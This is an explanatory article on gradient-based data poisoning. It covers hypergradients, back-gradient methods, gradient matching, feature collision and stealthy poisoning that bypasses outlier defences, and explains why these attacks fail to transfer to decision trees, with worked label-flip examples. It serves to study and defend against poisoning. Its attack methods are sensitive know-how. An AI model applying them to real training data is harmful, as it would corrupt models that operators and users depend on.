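# Limits of gradient-based data poisoning: why attacks designed for neural networks may not carry over to decision trees and forests

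## Background: poisoned training data, decision trees and forests

In a data poisoning attack, somebody changes or adds training examples so that the model trained on them misbehaves. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only some influence over the examples, and many systems routinely give outsiders that influence. For example, an email provider retrains its spam filter on messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate, and a spammer can open an account and mark messages too. Bursztein (2018), the head of Google's anti-abuse research, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spammer groups regularly tried this on Gmail by marking spam as "not spam" in bulk. They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

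Gmail's filter at that time combined several components, including a large linear classifier and a deep neural network. An attacker can use derivatives to compute poisoned training data for both kinds of model, and the best-studied attacks do this. Models for fraud detection, credit scoring and other tabular data are often decision trees or large collections of trees, which do not provide derivatives in the form these attacks require. Do attacks designed for neural networks still damage tree learners? Where they fail, is the tree learner safe, or does the attacker only need another method?

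The US standards institute NIST (2025) places poisoning in the training stage and evasion, the other large family of attacks, in the deployment stage. A spammer who rewords a message until a trained filter lets it through is practising evasion, since only the message has changed. Successful poisoning changes the model, so the input it later misclassifies may be ordinary. A model's resistance to one kind of attack is therefore poor evidence of its resistance to the other. A forest could classify slightly altered inputs correctly and still learn false labels from its training data.

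### What the attacker wants, can change and knows

An availability attack lowers the model's overall accuracy until legitimate users can no longer rely on it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers on poisoning, calls such attacks indiscriminate. A targeted attack changes the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs. A fraudster who wants a particular transaction approved would use a targeted attack, because the operator's routine tests would reveal a general fall in accuracy.

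A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen output whenever a trigger pattern is present. The attacker adds training examples that carry the pattern, all with the same chosen label, and the model learns to associate the pattern with that label. At test time, the attacker adds the pattern to any input they want the model to misclassify. The attacker must therefore control both some of the training data and the test inputs. According to NIST, no other attack in the literature requires this combination.

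The simplest way to poison training data is label flipping, which changes the labels of existing rows but not their features. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) gives the example of a rogue mailbox whose owner reports spam as legitimate mail to a filter that learns from user reports. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the features but someone else assigns the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, but antivirus software decides whether it counts as malware. An attacker with more freedom can insert new rows and choose both their features and their labels.

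A budget limits how much of the training data the attacker may poison. Without one, the attacker could replace the whole training set, and no learner would withstand it. Some authors state the budget as a number *k* of rows and others as a fraction *p* of the training data, so 50 flipped labels among 1,000 rows is *k* = 50 or *p* = 5%. Cinà and colleagues treat anything up to 10% as a small amount of poison and anything up to 30% as medium. Attacks with equal budgets can differ in strength. Flipping a label moves one row from the correct class to the wrong class, which changes the difference between the two counts by two, while inserting a row changes it by one.

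Attacks also differ in how much the attacker is assumed to know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption lets defenders plan for the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or none of this, and NIST uses the term gray-box for the range in between. An attacker who cannot see the target model can still collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it and compute poison against the surrogate, hoping that the poison transfers, meaning that it also works against the target. Many authors count this as black-box, although it requires some knowledge of the data or the model. When Cinà and colleagues wrote their survey, most black-box poisoning attacks had used this method.

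### Growing a single tree

A decision tree classifies an example by a series of yes-or-no tests. Each internal node holds a split, which compares one feature *f* with a threshold *v*. The example goes left if its value for that feature is at most *v* and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, whose label is the prediction. In a spam filter, the top split might test whether a message contains at most two links.

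The learner has to find good splits from labelled data. Suppose a node holds a set $D$ of training rows with two possible labels, +1 and −1, and let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the shares of the two labels in $D$. The entropy of the set measures how mixed the labels are:

$$H(D) = -\,p_+ \log_2 p_+ \;-\; p_- \log_2 p_-$$

It is 0 when all rows have the same label and 1 when the labels divide evenly. A split $(f, v)$ divides $D$ into a left part $D_L$ and a right part $D_R$. Its information gain is the fall in entropy that results, with each part weighted by its size:

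$$G(D, f, v) = H(D) - \left( \frac{|D_L|}{|D|}\, H(D_L) + \frac{|D_R|}{|D|}\, H(D_R) \right)$$

A set of ten messages, five spam and five legitimate, has an entropy of 1. If the test "at most two links" sends four legitimate messages and one spam to the left and the rest to the right, each side has an entropy of 0.72, and the gain is 0.28. If the test "at most five links" sends all five legitimate messages and three spam to the left, the right side contains only spam and is pure, but the larger left side has an entropy of 0.95, and the gain is 0.24. The learner chooses the threshold of two because its gain is higher. This comparison uses the labels only as counts on each side of a threshold.

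Calzavara and colleagues present the training procedure as a short recursive algorithm. The learner starts with all the training rows in a single node. It lists the candidate splits, which in the simplest version pair every feature with every value that the feature takes in the data, then computes the gain of each and keeps the best. It divides the rows by that split and applies the same procedure separately to each part. It stops when no candidate has a positive gain, or when the tree reaches a limit such as a maximum depth. The node where it stops becomes a leaf and takes the majority label of its rows. Some implementations replace entropy with another measure of mixture, such as Gini impurity, but otherwise follow the same procedure.

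The procedure is greedy. At each node it chooses the best immediate split, without checking whether a worse one would allow better splits further down, and it never revises a choice. The root split therefore determines which rows can reach each later node. The procedure chooses thresholds near the bottom of the tree from far fewer rows than at the root.

Training one tree takes little computation by machine learning standards. For *n* rows and *d* features, the learner sorts the rows at each node by each feature, which gives a worst-case running time on the order of $d\,n^2 \log n$. This running time matters to an attacker who retrains the tree thousands of times.

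### Forests and boosted trees

A single tree often predicts poorly on large or complicated datasets, and practitioners mostly use trees in ensembles. A random forest contains many trees trained independently. Each tree gets its own random sample of the training rows and can use only a random selection of the features, which some implementations fix for the whole tree and others redraw at every node. To classify an example, the forest returns the label that gets the most votes from its trees or, in some implementations, averages the trees' estimated probabilities.

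The sampling makes the trees differ, so their mistakes partly cancel in the vote. It also means a given training row is used to train only some of the trees. The learner commonly draws *n* rows with replacement from a training set of *n*, in which case any particular row is absent from about 37% of the samples.

Boosted trees depend on one another. The learner trains them in sequence, each one to correct the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. In the form that Friedman introduced in 2001, and that *Beyond Churn* (2026) applies to the customers of a bank, each new tree serves to reduce a differentiable loss, a smooth measure of how far the current predictions are from the labels. The leaves hold numbers instead of class labels. If $F_{m-1}(x)$ is the score that the first $m-1$ trees give to an example $x$, and $t_m(x)$ is the number in the leaf that $x$ reaches in the next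 tree, then

$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\, t_m(x),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size, usually well below 1.

Derivatives determine the numbers in the leaves. XGBoost, one of the common implementations, approximates the loss by a second-order Taylor expansion. For each training row $i$ it computes the first derivative $g_i$ and the second derivative $h_i$ of the loss with respect to the current score of that row. If a leaf adds a value $w$ to the score of every row in it, the loss changes by approximately

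$$\sum_i \left( g_i\, w + \tfrac{1}{2} h_i\, w^2 \right) + \tfrac{1}{2} \lambda w^2,$$

where the last term is a penalty on large values. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best value for the leaf:

$$w^* = -\,\frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sum_i h_i + \lambda}$$

The learner also ranks candidate splits by how much they reduce this approximate loss, where a single classification tree would use information gain.

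For the logistic loss, the usual choice with two classes, $g_i$ is the predicted probability of spam minus the label, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. A spam message to which the ensemble gives a probability of 0.9 contributes −0.1 to the sum. If somebody has flipped its label to "legitimate", the same message contributes +0.9, nine times as much and in the opposite direction. The rows that the ensemble currently gets wrong therefore have the most influence on the next tree, and boosting does not distinguish difficult rows from mislabelled ones.

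The gradients used to train boosted trees are derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's score for a row. Gradient-based attacks on neural networks instead need the derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to the training data.

### Why tree models remain common

Boosted trees were the default choice for tabular data for decades, but tabular foundation models have recently overtaken them on the standard benchmarks. These models are neural networks pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones, that predict on a new table by using its training rows as context. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports results on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that ranks models by Elo rating. Its model reaches 1866, while the best boosted trees, after tuning and ensembling, reach 1404 with LightGBM, 1394 with CatBoost and 1352 with XGBoost. On the usual Elo scale,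 the gap to LightGBM means winning more than nine comparisons in ten. The report comes from Prior Labs, which makes the model, but the margin is too wide to be explained by that conflict of interest.

Results are more mixed on data that more closely resemble practice. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced *BeyondArena*, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes very large tables and "grouped" tasks, in which the model must make predictions for a hospital or country that was not in its training data. The foundation models of that time did best on small tables with randomly chosen test rows. Tuned trees and conventional neural networks outperformed them on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. This finding carries some extra weight because several of the people behind it work at Prior Labs. The newer model of Jäger and colleagues has narrowed the gap. It still trails on the large,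 grouped and temporal datasets, but conventional neural networks achieve the best results there, so accuracy alone is no longer a strong general argument for trees.

Some kinds of data still favour trees. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared model families on 1,815 datasets and found almost a three-way tie, with boosted trees coming first on 31.6%, neural networks on 33.9% and an older version of TabPFN on 34.5%. The models were run largely with default settings, and foundation models such as TabPFN have improved since, so the tie may be out of date. A more durable finding is that the datasets on which trees won had markedly more skewed features. A threshold test depends on the order of the values, not the distances between them, so a few enormous transactions in a column of small ones do a tree little harm.

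Speed is probably the stronger reason. According to *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026), a fraud scorer has under 2 milliseconds to return a result. In the paper's measurements, boosted trees took 1.2 to 1.4 milliseconds on a single CPU core, while foundation models took 151 to 1,275 milliseconds on a GPU. The researchers therefore used a foundation model to label the training data, then trained XGBoost on those labels together with the original ones. The resulting model kept 96.5% of the foundation model's score and took 1.9 milliseconds. An organisation that does this gets part of the benefit of a foundation model but still deploys boosted trees.

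## How gradient-based poisoning finds its poison

An attacker who can insert one row into a training set has to choose its feature values. Trying every possibility is impractical because testing each one requires retraining the model and measuring its error. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker starts with an arbitrary row, calculates which small change to it would raise the model's error fastest, makes that change, retrains the model and repeats. The calculation is difficult because the row affects the error only through training.

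### The bilevel problem

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write an availability attack as two nested optimisations. The attacker has training data $D_{tr}$ and separate clean validation data $D_{val}$. They fix the label $y$ of the poison row in advance and choose its features $x$:

$$\max_{x}\; L(D_{val}, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}\big(D_{tr} \cup \{(x, y)\},\, w\big)$$

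$w$ denotes the model's parameters, such as the weights of a linear classifier. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that training minimises, including any penalty on large weights, and $L$ is the loss on the validation data. The problem is bilevel because the victim's ordinary training run (the inner problem) is nested inside the attacker's problem (the outer one). The poison row appears only in the inner problem, so it affects the outer one only by changing $w^*$.

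A targeted attack has the same structure. The attacker replaces the validation data with the chosen input, gives it the label they want, and minimises the loss instead of maximising it. In the version that Cinà and colleagues present, the objective also includes the loss on clean validation data, to keep the model accurate on other inputs.

### The hypergradient

To improve the poison row, the attacker needs the derivative of the validation loss with respect to $x$. By the chain rule, it has two factors:

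$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w L$$

The second factor, $\nabla_w L$, is how the validation loss changes with the parameters, and it is easy to compute for a differentiable model. The first factor, how the trained parameters change as the poison row moves, is harder to compute because $w^*$ comes from a training run and usually has no formula.

Demontis and colleagues obtain it from a property of the trained model. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient is zero:

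$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\big(D_{tr} \cup \{(x, y)\},\, w^*\big) = 0$$

This stationarity condition holds for every position of the poison row, each with its own $w^*$. If $x$ moves slightly, $w^*$ must therefore move by exactly the amount that keeps the gradient at zero. Differentiating the condition with respect to $x$ gives

$$\nabla_x \nabla_w \mathcal{L} + \left(\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L} = 0.$$

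Solving for the unknown factor and substituting it into the chain rule gives the hypergradient:

$$\nabla_x L = -\,\big(\nabla_x \nabla_w \mathcal{L}\big)\,\big(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_w L$$

The mixed derivative $\nabla_x \nabla_w \mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly a small movement of the poison row pushes on each parameter. The Hessian $\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes the curvature of the loss around its minimum. Its inverse converts the push into a displacement of the parameters. The rest of the data holds the parameters almost in place in directions where the loss curves steeply, but the same push moves them a long way in flat directions. The last factor converts the displacement into a change in validation loss.

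The attacker then takes a step along the hypergradient, moves the row back into the permitted range if necessary, retrains the model and repeats the process. In Demontis and colleagues' experiments, this procedure usually converged after about a hundred iterations. An attacker with several poison rows can optimise them one at a time.

### A ridge regression worked by hand

Ridge regression with one feature and no intercept is small enough to check by hand. It fits a line $y = wx$ by minimising

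$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \lambda w^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w^* = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda}.$$

With two clean points, (1, 1) and (2, 2), and $\lambda = 1$, the slope is 5/6, or 0.833. It would be 1 without the penalty. If the attacker adds the poison point (1, −1), the numerator falls to 4, the denominator rises to 7, and the slope drops to 0.571.

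Should the attacker move the poison to the left or to the right? The poison contributes $x(wx - y)$ to the training gradient, and the derivative of this term with respect to $x$ is $2wx - y$, or 2.143. The Hessian is a single number here, $\sum x_i^2 + \lambda = 7$. Therefore

$$\frac{dw^*}{dx} = -\frac{2.143}{7} = -0.306.$$

Moving the poison from 1 to 1.1 should lower the slope by about 0.031, to 0.541. Retraining with the poison at 1.1 gives a slope of 3.9/7.21, which is also 0.541.

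Suppose the attacker's validation data is the single point (3, 3), with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(3w - 3)^2$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $w$ is $9(w - 1)$, which is −3.857 here. Multiplying the two derivatives gives a hypergradient of 1.18. It is positive, so the attacker should move the poison to the right. The step to 1.1 raises the validation loss from 0.827 to 0.948, while the linear estimate is 0.945.

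If the attacker keeps going, the ascent ends at about $x = 10.6$, where the model's slope is −0.05 and it has lost the trend completely. If the poison must stay within the range of the clean data, the ascent stops at $x = 2$, where the slope is 0.3. The damage one row can do therefore depends heavily on the permitted range.

### What the derivation assumes

The calculation assumes that the trained model has a fixed number of parameters. Moving the poison row can change their values but never adds or removes a parameter. The poison's features must also be able to change by small amounts. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) kept only numeric columns because a value halfway between two shop identifiers has no meaning.

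The trained parameters must also change smoothly with the data. The stationarity condition must hold at the poison's current position and all nearby ones, and the training loss must have second derivatives. If a tiny change in one row can make the optimum jump, the derivative cannot be used to predict the jump.

The Hessian must be invertible. If the training loss is completely flat in some direction, many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so there is no single optimum whose movement can be tracked. A ridge penalty removes this problem. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, Costa and colleagues show that a penalty of $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ keeps the curvature at $2\lambda$ or more in every direction, so the optimum is unique.

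Finally, the validation loss must be differentiable. Accuracy is not, because a slight change in the parameters usually alters no predictions and occasionally flips one. Attackers therefore maximise a smooth loss and hope that this lowers accuracy. However, the loss can rise without a matching fall in accuracy. When Costa and colleagues raised the budget from 5% to 20% on Spambase, a spam-filtering dataset, the attacker's objective rose from about 908 to 998, but most of the fall in accuracy had already occurred at 5%.

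A decision tree, whose very structure depends on the data, meets almost none of these conditions.

### From support vector machines to logistic regression

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used this approach against a type of classifier that was then among the leading ones. A support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary between two classes to leave the widest possible margin. Some training points lie exactly on the margin, others violate it, and the rest lie outside it and do not affect the boundary.

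The solution changes smoothly as the poison moves only while no point passes from one of these groups to another. The attack therefore takes very small steps of fixed size and recomputes the SVM after each. It can stall if the poison ends up among the points that don't influence the solution, because its hypergradient is then zero and the attacker has no direction to follow.

The researchers tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. They copied an image from one class, gave it the other class's label and then adjusted its pixels. In selected runs, this single image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. At the first iteration the image was only mislabelled, so the further rise in error came from the optimisation. The adjusted images began to look like the digit they were falsely labelled as, and the lower part of the 7 straightened until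 it resembled a 1. The training sets were very small, and results varied widely when the researchers repeated the experiment on random samples.

Other learners needed their own derivations of the hypergradient. The SVM hypergradient contains similarities between the poison, the support vectors and the validation points, whereas the one Demontis and colleagues derived for logistic regression contains the predicted probabilities. According to Costa and colleagues, by 2015 researchers had also attacked ridge regression and two related linear methods, LASSO and the elastic net.

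Costa and colleagues avoid repeated retraining by adding the stationarity condition to the attacker's problem as a constraint and using a general-purpose solver to find the poison and the model's parameters together. They tested the attack on eight datasets, with the poison labels split evenly between the classes. At a budget of 5%, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on Spambase and by 13 on a banknote dataset, but by only 1.4 on breast cancer diagnoses. At 20%, accuracy on the banknote dataset fell by 29 points. The attack took less than a second on average on every dataset except Spambase.

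These figures come from a white-box attacker who could give the poison feature values that no real message or banknote would have. They are also not proven maxima, because the objective has many local peaks and it remains difficult to prove that an attack is the best possible, even for a model as simple as logistic regression.

### Neural networks: giving up the exact calculation

A network with a million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Training also usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, and many parameter settings fit the data about equally well. The exact hypergradient therefore can't be computed in practice, and researchers have replaced it with methods that need less computation and drop some of the assumptions.

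Influence functions drop the fewest. They estimate what happens when one training row receives slightly more weight. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, published in 2020, gives the formula, which in the present notation is

$$\frac{d w^*}{d \varepsilon_i} = -\,\big(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\big)^{-1}\, \nabla_w\, \ell(x_i, y_i, w^*),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on row $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is the extra weight. The inverse Hessian is the same as before, so the method still assumes a smooth and unique optimum. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) applied it to attacks on training data and noted that it measures only local changes. In the ridge example, adding the whole poison point to the clean data is already a large change. The influence estimate of the new slope is 0.528, while the true value is 0.571.

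For large networks, even multiplying by the inverse Hessian requires an approximation. Researchers are still improving these approximations, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses data poisoning as one of its test problems.

A different approach is to differentiate through the training run itself. Gradient descent produces the parameters by repeated small updates, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla_w \mathcal{L}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Each update is differentiable, so the dependence on the poison can be followed from one step to the next:

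$$\frac{\partial w_{t+1}}{\partial x} = \big(I - \eta \nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\big)\, \frac{\partial w_t}{\partial x} - \eta\, \big(\nabla_x \nabla_w \mathcal{L}\big)^{\!\top}$$

In the ridge example, starting from $w = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the derivative after each of the first five steps is −0.100, −0.210, −0.267, −0.291 and −0.301. It approaches the exact value of −0.306 without any inversion. The method works without a unique optimum or even a finished training run, but it requires a fixed list of parameters that training updates smoothly.

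Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) introduced this idea to poisoning in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. Computing such derivatives efficiently means working backward from the last training step to the first, which requires the parameters at every step. Muñoz-González and colleagues recover them by running the updates in reverse. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, point out that most training algorithms are not reversible and that rounding errors accumulate. Their method saves the parameters at a few points and reruns training from there to recover the rest.

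With it they computed exact derivatives through complete training runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they modified 2.5% of the training images and lowered accuracy from 92% to 78%. Under the same conditions, the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. When Cinà and colleagues wrote their survey, they considered it an open question whether an availability attack with a realistic budget could seriously harm a deep network. This experiment largely answers that question for an attacker who knows the training procedure.

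Engstrom and colleagues also found that a derivative can exist and still be useless. With ordinary training settings, the values they computed were often infinite and generally gave no useful direction, because the loss varied too erratically as the data changed. They had to make training smoother, for example by having the network average neighbouring values instead of taking their maximum. The resulting poison still worked on a network trained in the ordinary way, but less well, lowering accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%.

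Differentiating through many training steps is expensive, and some attacks avoid it altogether. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, developed gradient matching for targeted attacks. An attacker who could insert the target input with a false label would get what they want directly, because training would then follow the gradient of that mislabelled example. Geiping and colleagues assume that the attacker can't do this and can only make slight changes to correctly labelled images. They adjust those images until their combined training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled target. In other words, they maximise the cosine of the angle between

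$$\nabla_w\, \ell(x_{target},\, y_{false},\, w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i \nabla_w\, \ell(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i,\, w),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to image $i$ and $w$ holds the fixed parameters of a network that the attacker has trained on clean data. Each ordinary training step on the poison then also moves the victim's network towards the false label.

Gradient matching is equivalent to following the hypergradient with the inverse Hessian replaced by the identity matrix, apart from normalising the gradients' lengths. The replacement leaves the product of the mixed derivative and the gradient of the attacker's loss, and following this product aligns the poison's training gradient with the gradient of the attacker's loss. The method therefore does not require finding an optimum or computing a Hessian, but it still assumes that the victim learns by following gradients and that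 gradients computed on the attacker's network resemble the victim's.

Gradient matching needs one trained network and roughly one further pass through the training data. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison, an earlier attack that differentiated through two training steps on 24 networks, needed as much computation as nearly 9,000 passes. Gradient matching succeeded on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs, by altering 0.1% of the images too slightly for a person to notice easily.

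Feature collision uses even less of the training process. Many developers take a network that somebody else has trained, keep its layers as a fixed feature extractor $\phi$, and train only a new final layer. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) exploits this arrangement. The attacker takes a base image $b$ from the class they want the target $t$ to receive, and looks for a poison image $x$ that minimises

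$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert^2.$$

The first term moves the poison close to the target in feature space. The second term keeps the poison looking like the base image, so a human labeller gives it the base label. When the victim trains the final layer, the decision boundary has to shift to put the poison in the base class, and the nearby target is likely to end up on the same side.

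This attack needs only the derivative of $\phi$ with respect to its input, not a derivative of the training run. However, it depends heavily on $\phi$ staying fixed. Geiping and colleagues report that its success drops sharply when the victim trains the whole network from scratch. The attack may also fail if the attacker doesn't know the extractor, because two images that collide in one network may lie far apart in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this by optimising the poison against several extractors at once.

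### Poison that avoids detection

Maximising damage alone tends to produce conspicuous poison. In the ridge example, the strongest single point was at $x = 10.6$, five times as far out as any clean point, and a simple search for outliers would have removed it. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, add the risk of detection to the attacker's objective:

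$$\max_{D_p}\; \alpha\, \mathcal{L}(D_{val}, w^*) - (1 - \alpha)\, R(D_p)$$

$D_p$ is the set of poison points, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between damage and stealth. To define the risk $R$, the researchers fit a regression line to clean data and shift it up and down by one standard deviation of the errors. $R$ is the product of the poison's losses relative to the two shifted lines. For a single point, this product is smallest on either shifted line, at the edge of the normal scatter, so the poison pulls on the regression line without standing out from the clean data. The attack computes its hypergradient by differentiating through a shortened training run, so it works on both linear models and neural networks.

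The researchers tested it on four datasets, including loan interest rates and house prices, against three defences. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model to whichever rows currently have the smallest errors. With the stealthiest poison ($\alpha = 0.1$), most of the defences left the model with a larger error than no defence, because they discarded genuine points and kept the poison. Against an undefended model, stealthier poison (made with a lower $\alpha$) does less damage, and the attacker compensates by inserting more of it. The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the model but not which defence the victim used.

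All the attacks from 2012 to 2026 depend on derivatives of the target model or a similar one. With automatic differentiation, attackers no longer have to derive a new formula for every learner, but the learner must still be differentiable. Decision trees and random forests are not, so Demontis and colleagues suggest attacking them with either more complex strategies or a differentiable surrogate.

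## What it means that a tree learner has no usable gradient

Researchers often call decision trees non-differentiable, and the word covers two different problems. If $f_D(x)$ is the prediction for an input $x$ from a model trained on data $D$, gradient-based evasion needs the derivative with respect to $x$, and gradient-based poisoning needs the derivative with respect to the rows of $D$.

A model can have either derivative without the other. In linear regression with subset selection, the learner picks a few of the available features and fits a linear function to them. The prediction changes smoothly with the input, at a rate given by the fitted coefficients. But Breiman (1996) points out in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection* that changing a single training row can change which features the learner picks. When that happens, the fitted function jumps.

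If a tree's splits are fixed in advance, training only sets each leaf to the mean of the numerical labels in it. The prediction is constant within a leaf, so its derivative with respect to the input is zero there, but the prediction still varies smoothly with the training labels. For an ordinary decision tree, which also learns its splits, neither the derivative with respect to the input nor the one with respect to the training labels is useful.

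### Evasion without a slope

In an ensemble of trees, each input reaches one leaf in every tree, and the prediction depends only on those leaves. The prediction therefore stays constant until the input crosses a threshold in at least one tree. Its derivative with respect to the input is zero between thresholds and does not exist at thresholds where the prediction changes.

The lack of a usable gradient does not make a tree ensemble hard to evade. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes an attack that searches over combinations of leaves, one from each tree, instead of following a gradient. The attack starts from an input that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves it towards the original input, changing one tree's leaf at a time and keeping only changes that leave it misclassified.

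On boosted trees for handwritten digits, with 200 trees for each of the ten digits, a search that uses the model's tree structure took 0.237 seconds per image and found changes about twice the smallest possible size. An exact method needed 375 seconds. Two general-purpose attacks, which query the model without using its tree structure, took between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds and found changes 8 and 14 times the minimum. An attacker who can't use the standard tools for neural networks can therefore use a search suited to trees instead.

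### Poisoning and the choice of a split

The hypergradient multiplies two quantities: the change in the trained parameters when the poison row moves, and the change in the validation loss when the parameters move. For a tree, both are zero or undefined almost everywhere.

The validation loss has no usable slope with respect to a tree's parameters. *GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) describes a tree of fixed depth as a formula with a feature number and a threshold for each internal node and a class for each leaf. The feature numbers and leaf classes are discrete, so they can't change by small amounts. The threshold can, but the split is a step function, so its derivative with respect to the threshold is zero unless an example's value lies exactly on the threshold, where the derivative is undefined.

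The trained parameters also fail to respond smoothly to the data, because the learner chooses each split by comparison:

$$(f^*, v^*) = \arg\max_{(f,\,v)}\; G(D, f, v)$$

Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) note in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* that infinitely many thresholds are possible, but they divide a given training set in only finitely many ways. "At most four links" and "at most five links" are the same split if no message has exactly five. A small change in the data doesn't affect which split the learner chooses unless another candidate overtakes the current best, in which case the learner switches to it completely. Tree learning has no equation to differentiate like ridge regression's stationarity condition, which holds at every position of the poison row.

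Poisoning a tree is still a bilevel problem, because the attacker wants the training data whose resulting tree has the largest error, and training that tree is itself an optimisation. However, the attacker can't use derivatives to solve it. Calzavara and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that poisoning a tree cannot take the form of a traditional bilevel problem.

A smoother objective doesn't help much either. Attackers of linear models replace accuracy with a smooth loss, and one could do the same for a tree by treating the share of spam in each leaf as a probability. The loss would then respond to small changes in a training row's weight, but still not to small changes in the row's features, which are what a gradient-based attack adjusts.

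### One flipped label and a new root

A tree can be insensitive to most changes in its training data and very sensitive to one, as a small example shows. The training set has ten messages, five spam (+) and five legitimate (−), and the learner can split on two yes-or-no features, A and B.

| Number of messages | A | B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | + |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | + |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | − |
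| 4 | 0 | 0 | − |

Splitting on A puts all five spam messages and one legitimate message on one side, and the other four legitimate messages on the other, for a gain of 0.610. Splitting on B puts four spam messages and one legitimate message on one side, and one spam message and four legitimate ones on the other, for a gain of 0.278. The tree therefore splits on A at the root and classifies a message as spam if A = 1.

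An attacker who may flip one label has ten choices, but messages with the same features and label are interchangeable, so there are only four cases to calculate.

| Flipped message | Gain of A | Gain of B | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.610 | 0.278 | A |
| Spam with A = 1, B = 1 (four messages) | 0.420 | 0.125 | A |
| Spam with A = 1, B = 0 (one message) | 0.420 | 0.610 | B |
| Legitimate with A = 1, B = 1 (one message) | 0.971 | 0.610 | A |
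| Legitimate with A = 0, B = 0 (four messages) | 0.256 | 0.125 | A |

Nine of the ten flips leave A at the root and change no predictions. The other flip puts B at the root, because the side with B = 0 now contains only legitimate labels, while the side with A = 1 contains two legitimate labels. The new tree classifies a message as spam if B = 1.

The prediction has changed for two of the four feature combinations. One is A = 1, B = 0, as expected, because the only training message with those features is now labeled legitimate. The other is A = 0, B = 1, which does not appear in the training data and differs from the flipped message in both features. A flipped label can therefore change predictions for inputs that share no feature values with the flipped message.

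Now suppose the learner accepts fractional labels, and the decisive message counts as a fraction $t$ of a legitimate message and $1 - t$ of a spam message. The gains of A and B both change smoothly with $t$, but the root switches abruptly from A to B when $t$ reaches about 0.72. An attacker who differentiates the tree with respect to $t$ at $t = 0$ gets zero and might wrongly conclude that this label doesn't matter.

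The same pattern appears in larger datasets. With 1,000 messages in the same proportions, 100 are spam with A = 1 and B = 0. Flipping the labels of 71 of these leaves A at the root, and the 72nd flip replaces it with B. If the tree has a second level, a prediction also changes at the 51st flip, when legitimate labels become the majority in the leaf for A = 1 and B = 0. The other flips before the 72nd change no predictions, so an attacker who tests them one at a time sees no progress.

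Jumps are easier to cause deeper in a tree. Calzavara and colleagues explain that flipping one label is unlikely to change the best split at the root, but has more influence further down, where fewer rows remain. Most jumps therefore affect a small branch, and a few replace most of the tree.

### Instability

Statisticians studied these jumps in the 1990s because they were concerned about noise in the data, not attackers. Breiman called a learning procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in its predictions. He counted decision trees, subset selection and neural networks as unstable, and ridge regression and nearest-neighbour methods as stable.

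Instability is a different property from the lack of a derivative. Neural networks are differentiable but unstable, while nearest-neighbour methods are stable even though their predictions, like those of trees, change in steps. Ridge regression is both differentiable and stable, and trees are neither.

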